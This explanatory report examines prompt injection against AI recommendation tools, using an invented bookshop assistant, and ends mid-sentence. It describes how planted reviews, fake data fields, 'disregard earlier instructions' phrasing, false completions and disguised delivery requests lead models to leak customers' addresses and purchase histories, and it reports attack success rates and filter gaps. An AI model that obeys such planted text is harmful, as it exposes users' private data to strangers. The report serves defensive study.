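# Prompt injection against AI recommendation tools: how personal data leaks and what LLM firewalls can and cannot stop

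## How an AI recommendation tool uses personal data, and what prompt injection is

An AI recommendation tool uses a large language model (LLM) to suggest items or actions to a person, based on data about that person. An LLM is trained to continue text, and it processes all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Prompt injection occurs when the model treats text from someone without authority over the tool as an instruction, against the intention of the developer or the user. Such text can make the model disclose personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person, such as a name, an address or a list of past purchases.

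Older recommender systems learned from large tables of who had bought or watched what, and that data shaped the model's parameters during training. In many tools built on language models, the operator instead puts user data into the prompt at the time of each request, so the tool can serve a new customer without retraining. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and names Amazon and Google among the companies that have started using it in production.

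The drawback is that the model's input contains the customer's record in plain words. Cui (2025), in *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems*, reports that such prompts contain personal preferences, interaction histories and demographic attributes. In tests on films and books, Cui rebuilt prompts from the numerical scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, recovering nearly 65% of the items a user had interacted with and correctly inferring age and gender in 87% of cases. That attack is not prompt injection, which needs only text, because it relies on raw scores that a shopper in a chat window does not see.

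### One request, step by step

An invented online bookshop serves as the example throughout. It runs an assistant built on a language model. When a customer logs in, the assistant uses her name, delivery address and last twelve purchases, one of which is a guide to living with epilepsy. The assistant also reads the public reviews on the shop's site, which anyone with an account can post, and it can show links in its answers.

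The customer asks for a novel to read on a long train journey. The shop's software then assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The context begins with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to recommend books that are in stock, keep answers short, and keep customer data confidential.

The customer's record comes next. He and colleagues call the software for this step a prompt composer. In their film example, the finished prompt contains the titles the user has watched and an instruction to list ten more in order of likelihood. The bookshop's version lists the name, the address and the twelve books. The address isn't needed to choose a novel, but it is included because the same assistant answers questions about delivery.

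The customer's own message comes next. It may add personal data that the shop never had, for example if she mentions that the train is taking her to a hospital appointment. An AI agent can also write the message for her. An agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to search, query a database or send a message. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) describes a test set-up with a shopping agent that buys on the user's behalf. Its instructions are to start by explaining to the store's AI assistant what the customer needs. How much the shop learns about her then depends on how much her agent passes on.

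After receiving the request, the bookshop's software searches the catalogue and adds the titles, prices, publishers' descriptions and reviews it finds to the model's context. The model may also call a tool, for instance to check whether a parcel would reach the customer's address before Friday, and the result goes into the context as more text. The model then answers with a few novels, a line about each and links to their product pages.

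| Part of the bookshop's context | Who wrote it | Personal data in it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's developer | None |
| Profile and purchase history | The shop, from its own records | Name, address, twelve purchases |
| The request | The customer or her agent | Whatever she or the agent mentions |
| Catalogue entries | The shop and outside publishers | None |
| Reviews | Anyone with an account | At most the reviewer's own |
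| Tool results | The shop's or a courier's software | Delivery details tied to her address |

The purchase history is the most revealing entry. A guide to living with epilepsy suggests a diagnosis, even if she bought the book for her brother. The same sequence also contains sentences written by strangers, a few hundred tokens later. The model has no reliable way to treat the user's words as instructions and text from a web page only as data, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Pays the Price?*, a study of attacks on shopping agents.

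Leaving the reviews out would remove that opening, but it would also make the bookshop's recommendations less useful to customers, because the tool would ignore what readers thought of a book. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) considers the same step for a shopping agent and rejects it, because an agent without access to reviews cannot reliably measure the quality of what it finds.

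In his blog series *Prompt injection*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that a system is vulnerable to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The bookshop's assistant meets all three conditions because it has the customer's record and the strangers' reviews, and a link can carry information to an outside address.

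### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the tool. For example, someone opens an account at the bookshop, starts a chat and tells the assistant to drop its task and print the customer data it holds. If the model complies, the attacker may get the shop's system prompt but no other customer's data, because the chat's context contains only that prompt and the attacker's own name, address and purchases.

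Other customers are at risk only if the tool can reach their records, for example if the assistant can query the order database with any customer number. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar risk in a booking assistant. A user reserves a table for six and, under dietary preferences, asks for all the allergies that earlier customers have recorded. One remedy in the paper is to give the agent the same access as the user it acts for, so that even a malicious user cannot learn sensitive information about anyone else.

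A recommender can also expose other people's records without querying a database. Some system prompts include worked examples of good recommendations, and these can be the histories of real customers. He et al. tested prompts with one to ten such examples. They note that simply asking the model to repeat the examples can extract the private information, though instructions in the prompt block such requests fairly easily.

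Their own attacks use ordinary-looking requests for recommendations to find out only whether a particular person's record is among the examples. The attacker must already know that person's history. The two defences they tried weakened the attacks in a few cases, but the attacks remained effective overall. The invented bookshop does not use other customers' records as examples, so an instruction typed there can reach those customers' data only if a tool fetches it.

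In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in material the tool will read. At the bookshop, the attacker posts a review of a popular novel and includes a passage addressed to the assistant. Days later, when the customer asks for a novel for her train journey, the software retrieves that book with its reviews, and the planted passage enters the model's context alongside her name, her address and the epilepsy guide. If the model follows the passage, any data it leaks will be the customer's.

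The attacker in this case never opened the chat, had no access to the database and did not know who the victim would be. Any customer whose question brings up the review can become a victim. Restricting the assistant to the customer's own records does not help, because those are the records that leak. *Design Patterns* describes the same limitation in its booking assistant, which is still exposed to text from service providers even when it can access only the user's own data. In one example, a hotel description contains an instruction to copy the user's data into the booking's comments field.

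An attacker can also trick the victim into entering the injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes a web page that adds an injection to text as the user copies it, so that the user unknowingly pastes it into the chat. The injection arrives through the chat box, as in a direct injection, but an outsider wrote it and the user's data is at risk, as with the planted review.

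Wang and colleagues built StakeBench, a benchmark of 264 attack cases, and ran it on OneStopMarket, an existing test platform that models an online shop. They tested two browsing agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini-2.5-Flash, both models from 2025. For indirect injection, the attacker could plant text only where ordinary participants can write, in reviews, ratings and sellers' product information. For direct injection, the attacker controlled the user's own input. Over 3,168 attacked runs, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, was 41.67% to 68.59% for indirect injection, depending on the combination of agent and model, and 76.85% to 92.28% for direct injection.

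Attacks on the shopper, rather than on sellers or the platform, succeeded in about half of the indirect runs but materially disrupted the shopper's own task in fewer than one run in five. A targeted shopper would often get the product she asked for and notice nothing wrong.

These figures may not apply directly to a bookshop. The category of attacks on the shopper includes induced purchases and order tampering as well as disclosure. Disclosure of order or payment data had the lowest success rate of all the aims tested, though it still worked in a non-trivial share of runs. The agents were also browsing on the shopper's behalf, whereas the bookshop's assistant belongs to the shop. Wang and colleagues evaluated no defences, so the rates are for agents without an added filter. The results do show that an attacker with no access to the underlying system can use a plain review to make a shopping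 agent act against its user's interests.

An injection can also bias the tool's recommendations. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, listed this alongside the leaking of private data in an October 2025 statement that Willison quotes. This report focuses on data leaks.

### The first reports

The earliest of the 2022 reports came from the company Preamble, which privately told OpenAI on 3 May about the vulnerability in GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. The Preamble team published an academic paper on 5 September, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2022). The company made its exchange with OpenAI public on 22 September in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022).

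Two people came up with the name "prompt injection" in 2022. On 13 May, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built around GPT-3 might be open to "a prompt-injection attack", and Willison (2025) credits that post with coining the term. The post did not catch on, and Willison arrived at the same name four months later, after Riley Goodside published a set of examples on 11 September. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to output something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when Goodside's prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks.

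The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, explained why this was a security problem. Developers were building products by adding whatever the user typed to the end of their own instructions. He compared it to SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a program pastes a user's input into a command and the database executes part of the input. A good remedy for databases is to send the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture.

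He also showed that an injection could make GPT-3 print its own prompt. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, published that November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured how often both kinds of attack succeeded. They used "goal hijacking" for making the model output a chosen phrase and "prompt leaking" for extracting the developer's instructions. Using simple handwritten attacks on the GPT-3 models of 2022, they reached success rates of up to 58.6% for hijacking and 23.6% for leaking across 35 application prompts. Those tests leaked the application's instructions, but in a tool like the bookshop's, the prompt also contains a customer's address.

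All of this assumed that the attacker typed the prompts. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that do not require this. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, as well as on code-completion tools and their own GPT-4 applications. Bing Chat could read the page the user had open in the browser, and they found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the text was invisible to the user. They listed theft of users' personal information as one possible consequence, with the model either persuading users to reveal it in conversation or sending it out through a side channel.

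People proposed filters for prompt injection as soon as it was named. Within days of Goodside's examples, they suggested using a second AI prompt to check whether an injection had taken place. Willison's post already includes a counterexample by Marco Buono, in which the injected text also tells the checker to report nothing, and this works.

An LLM firewall is a layer outside the model that inspects, blocks or rewrites text going into or out of the model. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca et al., 2026), by a team at the security vendor NeuralTrust, describes a firewall that sits between the user and the application and also checks an agent's tool calls.

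## Why a language model obeys instructions hidden in its material

The planted review in the bookshop works because a language model has no separate channel for commands.

### From text to a single sequence

When the customer asks for a train novel, the software splits the whole context into tokens, replaces each token with a number and puts the numbers in one row. The model calculates from that row which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats this until the answer is complete. Any token in the row can influence the answer. A sentence in a review enters the calculation in the same way as a sentence in the system prompt, and no step checks who wrote it.

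Developers use markers to separate the system prompt, the user's turn and the results of tool calls. But the markers are tokens too, and they affect the answer only as far as the model learned in training to give them weight. The shop can stop a reviewer from entering the genuine markers, but it's much harder to stop a reviewer from writing text that has the same effect on the model.

Models learn to obey instructions in a later stage of training. A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses, nearly all of which carry out the instruction. These instructions can appear anywhere in the text, since some users put their request first and others paste in a long article and add the request at the end. The model learns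 to respond to any text that has the form of a request, including a request in a review.

A rule to ignore all instructions outside the user's own message would break useful functions. When the customer asks how to return a damaged book, she wants the assistant to use the commands on the shop's returns page (print the label, pack the book, take it to the post office). Whether an instruction in the material deserves attention depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and the tokens are poor evidence of either.

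### The target task and the injected task

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, turned this into a definition that researchers can test against. The application has a target task, made up of an instruction *s* and data *x*. Without an attack, the software joins the two and the model *f* returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), where ⊕ means that one text follows the other. The attacker has an injected task, with its own instruction *s′* and data *x′*. The attacker cannot change *s*, but can replace *x* with altered data *x̃*:

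*x̃* = *A*(*x*, *s′*, *x′*)

Here *A* is the attack method, which combines the three texts. The model now returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*), and the attack succeeds if the model completes the injected task instead of the target task.

In the bookshop, *s* is the system prompt together with the request for a train novel, and *x* is the catalogue text with its reviews. The attacker's *s′* is an order to pass on the customer's details, and *x′* could be the outside address to send them to. The altered data *x̃* is the catalogue text with one more review. The shop, not the attacker, supplies the customer's name, address and purchases, and the model processes them together with the review.

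Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows only that the application uses a language model, not which model it is or what instructions it has been given. Someone who posts a book review is in roughly the same position.

The word "instead" in the definition fits data leaks less well, because a thief gains most if the model completes both tasks, as it often did in the shopping tests by Wang and colleagues. For leaks, the useful measure is whether the model completed the injected task, regardless of whether it also completed the other one.

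### How attackers word the passage

The simplest attack adds the attacker's instruction to the end of the genuine data, so that *x̃* = *x* ⊕ *s′* ⊕ *x′*. It relies entirely on the model's tendency to follow instructions. Most attackers add wording that makes the instruction more likely to work, and a few types recur.

One type of prompt injection tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Perez and Ribeiro used this in their 2022 tests on GPT-3. It probably works because people change their minds in conversation, and a helpful assistant should then follow the latest request.

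Another type of attack makes the task look finished. The attacker writes what looks like the model's answer to the target task, then puts a new order after it, where the user's next request would normally come. In a bookshop review, this could be a short, complete recommendation followed by the attacker's order. Liu and colleagues combined a false completion with a few formatting characters and an order to disregard earlier instructions. Across ten models and seven tasks, the combination was consistently effective and did better than the methods used alone.

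An attacker can also claim authority, for example by presenting the passage as a notice from the shop's developer or security team. A human employee could call the security team to check, but the model has only the text unless the developer gives it another way to verify the sender.

The hardest type of injection to recognise presents the leak as a routine step. The hotel description in *Design Patterns* did this by asking for the user's data in a comments field. At the bookshop, an attacker might write that the assistant needs to include the customer's address for a delivery estimate. *Know Thy Enemy* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers increasingly hide their aim in normal-looking content, which makes it difficult for a model to tell where the legitimate text ends.

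These types are not a complete list, and attackers combine them freely. Small changes to an attack also matter a great deal. In one test, described in the section on adaptive attackers, changing only the wording moved the success rate from 0 to 100%.

### Planted data without an instruction

An injection does not need to contain an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the model treats an outsider's text as trusted data. Trusted data comes from the tool, such as the sender's address that an email service attaches to a message, while untrusted data is anything an outsider can fill in, such as the body of the email. Both reach the model in the same block of text, separated only by punctuation and labels.

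In the paper's email example, the attacker sends a message whose body contains the punctuation and field names of a second message, apparently from a colleague called Alice. The email software treats all of it as the body of one message, but the model treats it as two and attributes the second to Alice.

An attacker could write a bookshop review that appears to end partway through, then continues with what looks like the shop's own catalogue entry for the novel, including a link to a product page on the attacker's site. The assistant would then recommend the novel and link to it, as the customer asked, and she would end up on the attacker's site.

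Choi and colleagues tested six models from the second half of 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On JSON, a common format for structured data, the attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases. With GPT-5.2, fake punctuation made of substitutes such as dollar signs or curly quotation marks worked about as well as a close imitation, although an ordinary program would have rejected the substitutes.

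In a simulated office and travel environment, 0.2% of 935 existing instruction injections succeeded against an agent running on GPT-5.2, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections. The instruction injections came from an established benchmark, so an attacker who writes new ones would probably succeed more often. Even so, the developers' training against injected instructions did little against planted data. Most of the added defences that Choi and colleagues tried did not stop it either, but a strict version of the design-level separation covered in a later section did.

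A less demanding measure adds a random code to each field name so an outsider cannot forge a matching field. It cut the attack success rate to 28.7% and barely affected ordinary tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. A shop's list of books or reviews seems vulnerable to the same method.

The 49.1% may not hold for the bookshop, because the attacker in these tests knew the exact format in which the agent received its data. A shop assembles the context on its own server, where outsiders can't see it, and Choi and colleagues concede that an attacker may then not be able to extract the format from the model. False claims also sometimes fail to sway a model. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which planted comments claimed that a piece of code had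 already passed an audit. The comments made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight code-review models. They were still recognizable as comments, however, whereas Choi and colleagues disguised the source of the data.

### Why the database remedy does not carry over

The remedy for SQL injection, which Willison hoped to see copied for language models, is the parameterised query. When a visitor uses the bookshop's ordinary search box, the program sends the database a command with an empty slot for the search term. The database works out the command's structure before the term goes into the slot as a value, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a book title to look for, even if the text contains a valid command.

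In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that a language model does not separate instructions from data as a database can. A database treats commands and stored values as different kinds of thing, so engineers can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train it to prioritise some text, label the data or search for attacks, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection can be.

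David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy" instead. This is an older computer security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. At the bookshop, the assistant can use the customer's address and the reviewer cannot, so the reviewer needs the assistant to act for him. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He therefore recommends that the developer limit what the model can do when someone confuses it. He adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system if the remaining risk is too high.

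The argument is convincing about guarantees, but it doesn't show how often a model will fail. Labelling the data can make failures much rarer. Breitinger and colleagues cite a method called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the developer's instructions. It reduced attack success from over 50% to below 2%, although its inventors warned that an attacker who learns a fixed marking scheme can imitate it.

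A 2% failure rate is also more serious in security than in spelling correction, because attackers deliberately look for the wordings that get through.

### Training a model to resist injections

The weight a model gives to the markers in its context comes from training, so developers can try to train it to give them more. OpenAI's 2024 instruction hierarchy ranks the system prompt first, then the user, then tool results and other retrieved material. The model is trained on examples where these levels conflict, and learns to follow the higher one. A model trained this way should follow the system prompt's instruction to keep customer data confidential, even if a review contains an order to reveal the customer's address.

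StruQ, short for structured queries, similarly separates the prompt into two parts, one for the instruction and one for the data. The developers train the model on examples in which the data contains an injected instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign, a related method, trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt containing an injection, teaching it to prefer the answer that performs the user's task over the one that obeys the injection.

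Chang and colleagues see two weaknesses in this kind of training. The model may do poorly on types of attack missing from its examples, and a boundary between roles is of limited help when the injected text blends in with its surroundings. Their own method, InstruCoT, trains the model to list every instruction it finds in the context, compare each one with the system prompt and decide which to follow before it answers.

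The tests used four small open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The trained models resisted injections that sought private or confidential information in 98.0% of cases on average, better than all the comparison methods. This is a good result for the bookshop's problem, but the models are likely to be weakest against a leak that looks like part of the assistant's job. The bookshop's system prompt allows the assistant to use the address for delivery questions, so an injected "delivery" step may not obviously conflict with it.

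High scores of this kind have also tended to fall when defences are retested. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) retested existing defences in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, using more varied prompts and attacks adapted to each defence, and found them less successful than earlier papers had reported. They also argue that researchers should check whether a defence damages the model's general abilities, because a model that ignores too many instructions is not much use even if it is secure.

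### What the system cards report

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's tests and risks. Several cards now include success rates for prompt injection attacks, which depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an example from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

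If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured success rate over a hundred attempts is lower, which suggests that attempts almost always fail in some situations and succeed quickly in others. An attacker who finds a weak situation can keep using it.

An injection's chance of success also depends on where the model is working. According to VentureBeat's report on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed when Anthropic tested the model in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Adding safeguards around the model lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

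Claude Opus 5 was released in July 2026. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a comparison for it that allowed 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* identifies the test as Gray Swan's and adds the figure for the previous Opus model.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
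|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan, earlier results | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan, 2026 comparison | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Gray Swan, 2026 comparison | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier |
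| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Gray Swan, 2026 comparison | 1 / 15 | 3.1% / 20.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan, 2026 comparison | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier |

The differences in how well models resist injection are large enough to matter to a shop choosing one, and they also exist within a single family. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 30.4% of cases against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, the less capable versions of GPT-5.6. A shop that picks a smaller model to save money may get a weaker defence. An attacker with free accounts could make 15 attempts simply by posting 15 reviews.

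Figures from different tests are hard to combine because developers count differently. Anthropic reported that only 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 in a browser succeeded without added safeguards, although the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Because the rate counts every attempt, it stays low even if one attempt in a hundred eventually works. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* points out that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services. The card also gave a robustness score, where higher is better.

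Some of the best results come from the model and its safeguards combined. VentureBeat reports that browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. A bookshop that connects the same model to its own website can't assume it gets the same protection.

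Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), it performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but Anthropic warns that in some circumstances the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. These are Anthropic's own evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, covers prompt injection and jailbreaks in separate sections.

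## How prompt injection differs from jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. A bookshop customer who talks the shop's assistant into explaining how to build a bomb has jailbroken it, whereas a stranger's review that makes the assistant pass on the customer's address is a prompt injection. People often use the two names interchangeably, but some filters on the market are built to stop only one of them.

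### Five points of comparison

| Point | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Usually the user | A user, or an outsider who never opens the chat |
| Whose rule the attack breaks | The model maker's, set in safety training | The developer's or the user's |
| Who suffers | Mostly people outside the conversation | Often the user, sometimes the shop or its other customers |
| Is the output forbidden in itself? | Usually | Often not |
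| What a defence must recognise | Harmful content in a request or an answer | An instruction from someone with no right to give it |

A jailbreaker normally sees each refusal and can try again. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which surveys and tests guardrails (filters around a model), includes attacks that steer a conversation towards a harmful topic over several turns. Someone who plants an injection in a review can't steer the victim's conversation this way, because he writes one text and never sees the reply. He can, however, test the text on his own account first.

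A prompt injection can happen without an attacker. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a security non-profit, keeps a list of the main risks for LLM applications. Its entry *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* gives the example of a company that puts an instruction in a job description to identify applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know the instruction is there triggers it by using a language model.

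Jailbreaks typically break rules that apply more widely than those broken by prompt injection. A model should refuse to explain bomb-making whether a bookshop or a bank deploys it, so the model maker can train that refusal once for everyone. An injection often breaks a rule specific to one deployment. A bookshop wants its assistant to keep addresses private, while a courier might want the same model to read addresses to drivers. The developer can state such a rule in the system prompt, but in an experiment described in the section on adaptive attackers, removing the confidentiality policy hardly changed the leak rate.

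### Why the words alone do not show the offence

Wang, Ji and colleagues define a successful jailbreak by the model's output. A judge compares the response *R* with a harmful objective *G*, and the attacker looks for the prompt *P* that makes a positive verdict most likely:

sup*ₚ* Pr[JUDGE(*R*, *G*) = True], where *R* is the model's response to *P*

Here "sup" stands for the highest probability the attacker can reach with any prompt. In their tests, GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 for how harmful and detailed it was, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Scoring requires the objective and the response, but not the identity of whoever wrote the prompt.

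That missing information matters in the bookshop. If the customer asks where her parcel is going, replying with her address is ordinary service. It becomes a leak when the assistant gives the same address to an outside "delivery partner" because of an instruction in a planted review. A judge that receives only the address can't tell these cases apart, so it must either let the leak through or stop the customer from checking her own delivery.

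To tell the two cases apart, a defence needs information about whose instruction produced the text and who will receive it. Liu and colleagues' definition in the previous section covers the source of the instruction, because it separates the attacker's injected task from the application's target task.

### The dispute over the terms

Willison (2024) wrote *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* because he kept seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He defines prompt injection as attacks on applications that are built on language models and join untrusted user input to a developer's trusted prompt. Jailbreaking, as he defines it, is attacks that try to subvert the safety filters built into the models. He writes that an attack is prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted text have been joined.

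By that test, someone who sends a trick question about explosives directly to a model, with no application around it, is jailbreaking. The test is less decisive when the same person types the question into a public chatbot, because most chatbots have a system prompt, so the user's text is combined with trusted text. The distinction then depends on the attacker's target, which is still the model's safety training rather than the developer's instructions.

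Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, writes that he used to consider jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection. He took prompt injection to mean tricking a model into doing something bad, and jailbreaking to mean tricking it into breaking a company's terms of service. A discussion on X involving Goodside, Willison and Greshake persuaded him that the two are distinct problems. According to Learn Prompting, which published his post, the discussion started when Goodside presented an injection in invisible text and another user questioned whether it was prompt injection.

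Pillar Security's *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks* reports that OWASP's 2025 list classified jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Pillar Security, a security vendor, sees some logic in this because both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input. A jailbreak also goes against the developer's intention, since the developer of a bookshop assistant doesn't want it to explain bomb-making. But the vendor objects that the grouping can hide differences that matter when a company evaluates tools or designs controls.

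OWASP published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August 2026. Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents, summarises the edition's definition of prompt injection as input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, which is still broad enough to include a jailbreak. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists three additions to the entry: injections that persist in memory, the wider damage an agent can do, and attacks through images, audio or video. It does not list a distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking.

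The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses definitions closer to Willison's. Its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way untrusted input is joined to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. It defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output, for example by stopping it from refusing. In a direct prompting attack the attacker is the user, so a planted review would not count as a jailbreak under this definition, whatever it made the model write.

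In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) describe prompt injections as inputs that induce a model to follow unintended instructions, and jailbreaks as prompts designed to bypass the model's safeguards and training. They concede that the boundary can be ambiguous but treat the two as distinct threats.

Terminology varies among the tested detectors. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield uses "jailbreak" for direct attacks and "prompt injection" for indirect ones, and Meta's Prompt Guard makes a similar distinction. Under those labels, a thief who types an instruction into the bookshop's chat to get other customers' records is jailbreaking, even though he is attacking the shop's access rules. Protect AI says it did not train its second detector to detect jailbreaks, while Nvidia built NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect to detect them.

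Test datasets can also mix prompt injections with jailbreaks. Hackett and colleagues took 650 attack samples from a public prompt injection dataset and had 476 left after removing the jailbreaks. By their count, more than a quarter of the samples were jailbreaks, so a detector's score on all 650 would partly measure how well it detects jailbreaks.

### Attacks that fit both descriptions

An attacker can use jailbreak wording inside an injection. If a review simply told the bookshop's assistant to send off the customer's address, the model's safety training might lead it to refuse. The attacker could then put the instruction inside a role-play in which the usual rules do not apply. The review is still an injection, because a stranger wrote it and it harms the customer, but it also tries to get around the safety training. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how jailbreak tactics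 can help an injection succeed, but treats the two as distinct techniques.

A jailbreak filter has a reasonable chance of catching that review because jailbreaks often use this kind of role-play. The filter has fewer signs to detect if the attacker drops the role-play and presents the leak as a routine delivery step.

An injection can also jailbreak a model. For example, a planted review could make the assistant write abuse that its safety training is meant to prevent, and show it to a customer who asked it to recommend a novel.

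Extracting the system prompt can also count as both prompt injection and jailbreaking. If the developer has told the assistant not to reveal its instructions, the user's message overrides that instruction, which is why Perez and Ribeiro treated prompt leaking as a form of prompt injection. If the model maker has also trained the model to keep system prompts confidential, the same message gets around that training, as a jailbreak does.

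OWASP's 2026 list has a separate entry for this result, whatever the attack is called. Hidden Context Exposure covers extracting system prompts, tool descriptions and other instructions that users don't normally see. A customer's address belongs under Sensitive Information Disclosure, which Respan summarises as confidential data reaching an unauthorised channel. That description fits the bookshop well because it depends on where the address goes, not how the text reads.

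The leaked prompt can still put customers at risk. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition treats such exposure as an amplifier of other attacks, because an attacker who knows an application's rules can aim an injection more precisely. For example, if the bookshop's system prompt says the assistant may use addresses for delivery questions, an attacker who reads it knows to disguise the instructions in the next review as a delivery question. OWASP therefore advises developers to assume that attackers can discover hidden context and to keep secrets out of it.

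### What a jailbreak score says about injection

A filter trained on harmful requests learns to recognise subjects such as weapons or hate speech, and perhaps the wording people use to get around a refusal. A planted review can contain neither, because it can politely ask for a delivery estimate using only words that are normal in a shop.

Wang, Ji and colleagues tested five jailbreak filters that use a language model to check the input, first on nine jailbreak methods and then on 203 prompt injections from a public dataset. The jailbreak figures below are averages over the nine methods, from tests in which the filters protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024.

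| Filter | Jailbreaks let through | Injections let through |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 91.1% |
| SelfDefend, direct version | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| SelfDefend, intent version | 36.1% | 74.9% |
| WildGuard | 35.2% | 65.5% |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 68.0% |

All five filters let through a larger share of the injections than of the jailbreaks, and their ranking changed. GuardReasoner was the best against jailbreaks but only third against injections. The direct version of SelfDefend rose from fourth to first. It also wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, more than any other filter in the study, so its higher rank may partly come from flagging more requests of every kind.

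The gap is larger for ready-made jailbreaks than the averages suggest. Of 1,000 jailbreak prompts circulated online, GuardReasoner let through 0.9% and WildGuard 3.3%. The averages are much higher because they include harder methods, such as an adaptive attack over several turns that got past all five filters at least 96% of the time. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its filter stops 99% of known jailbreak prompts, even though the same filter might miss two injections in three.

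The filters kept checking for threats but often classified the injected text as safe. The injections did not take over the filters themselves, a better outcome than Buono's 2022 example might have suggested.

Addagada (2026), in *Semalith v1.4*, reports a wider gap for two newer filters. This is a single-author preprint that promotes the author's own detector, so the figures for its competitors need some caution. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags:

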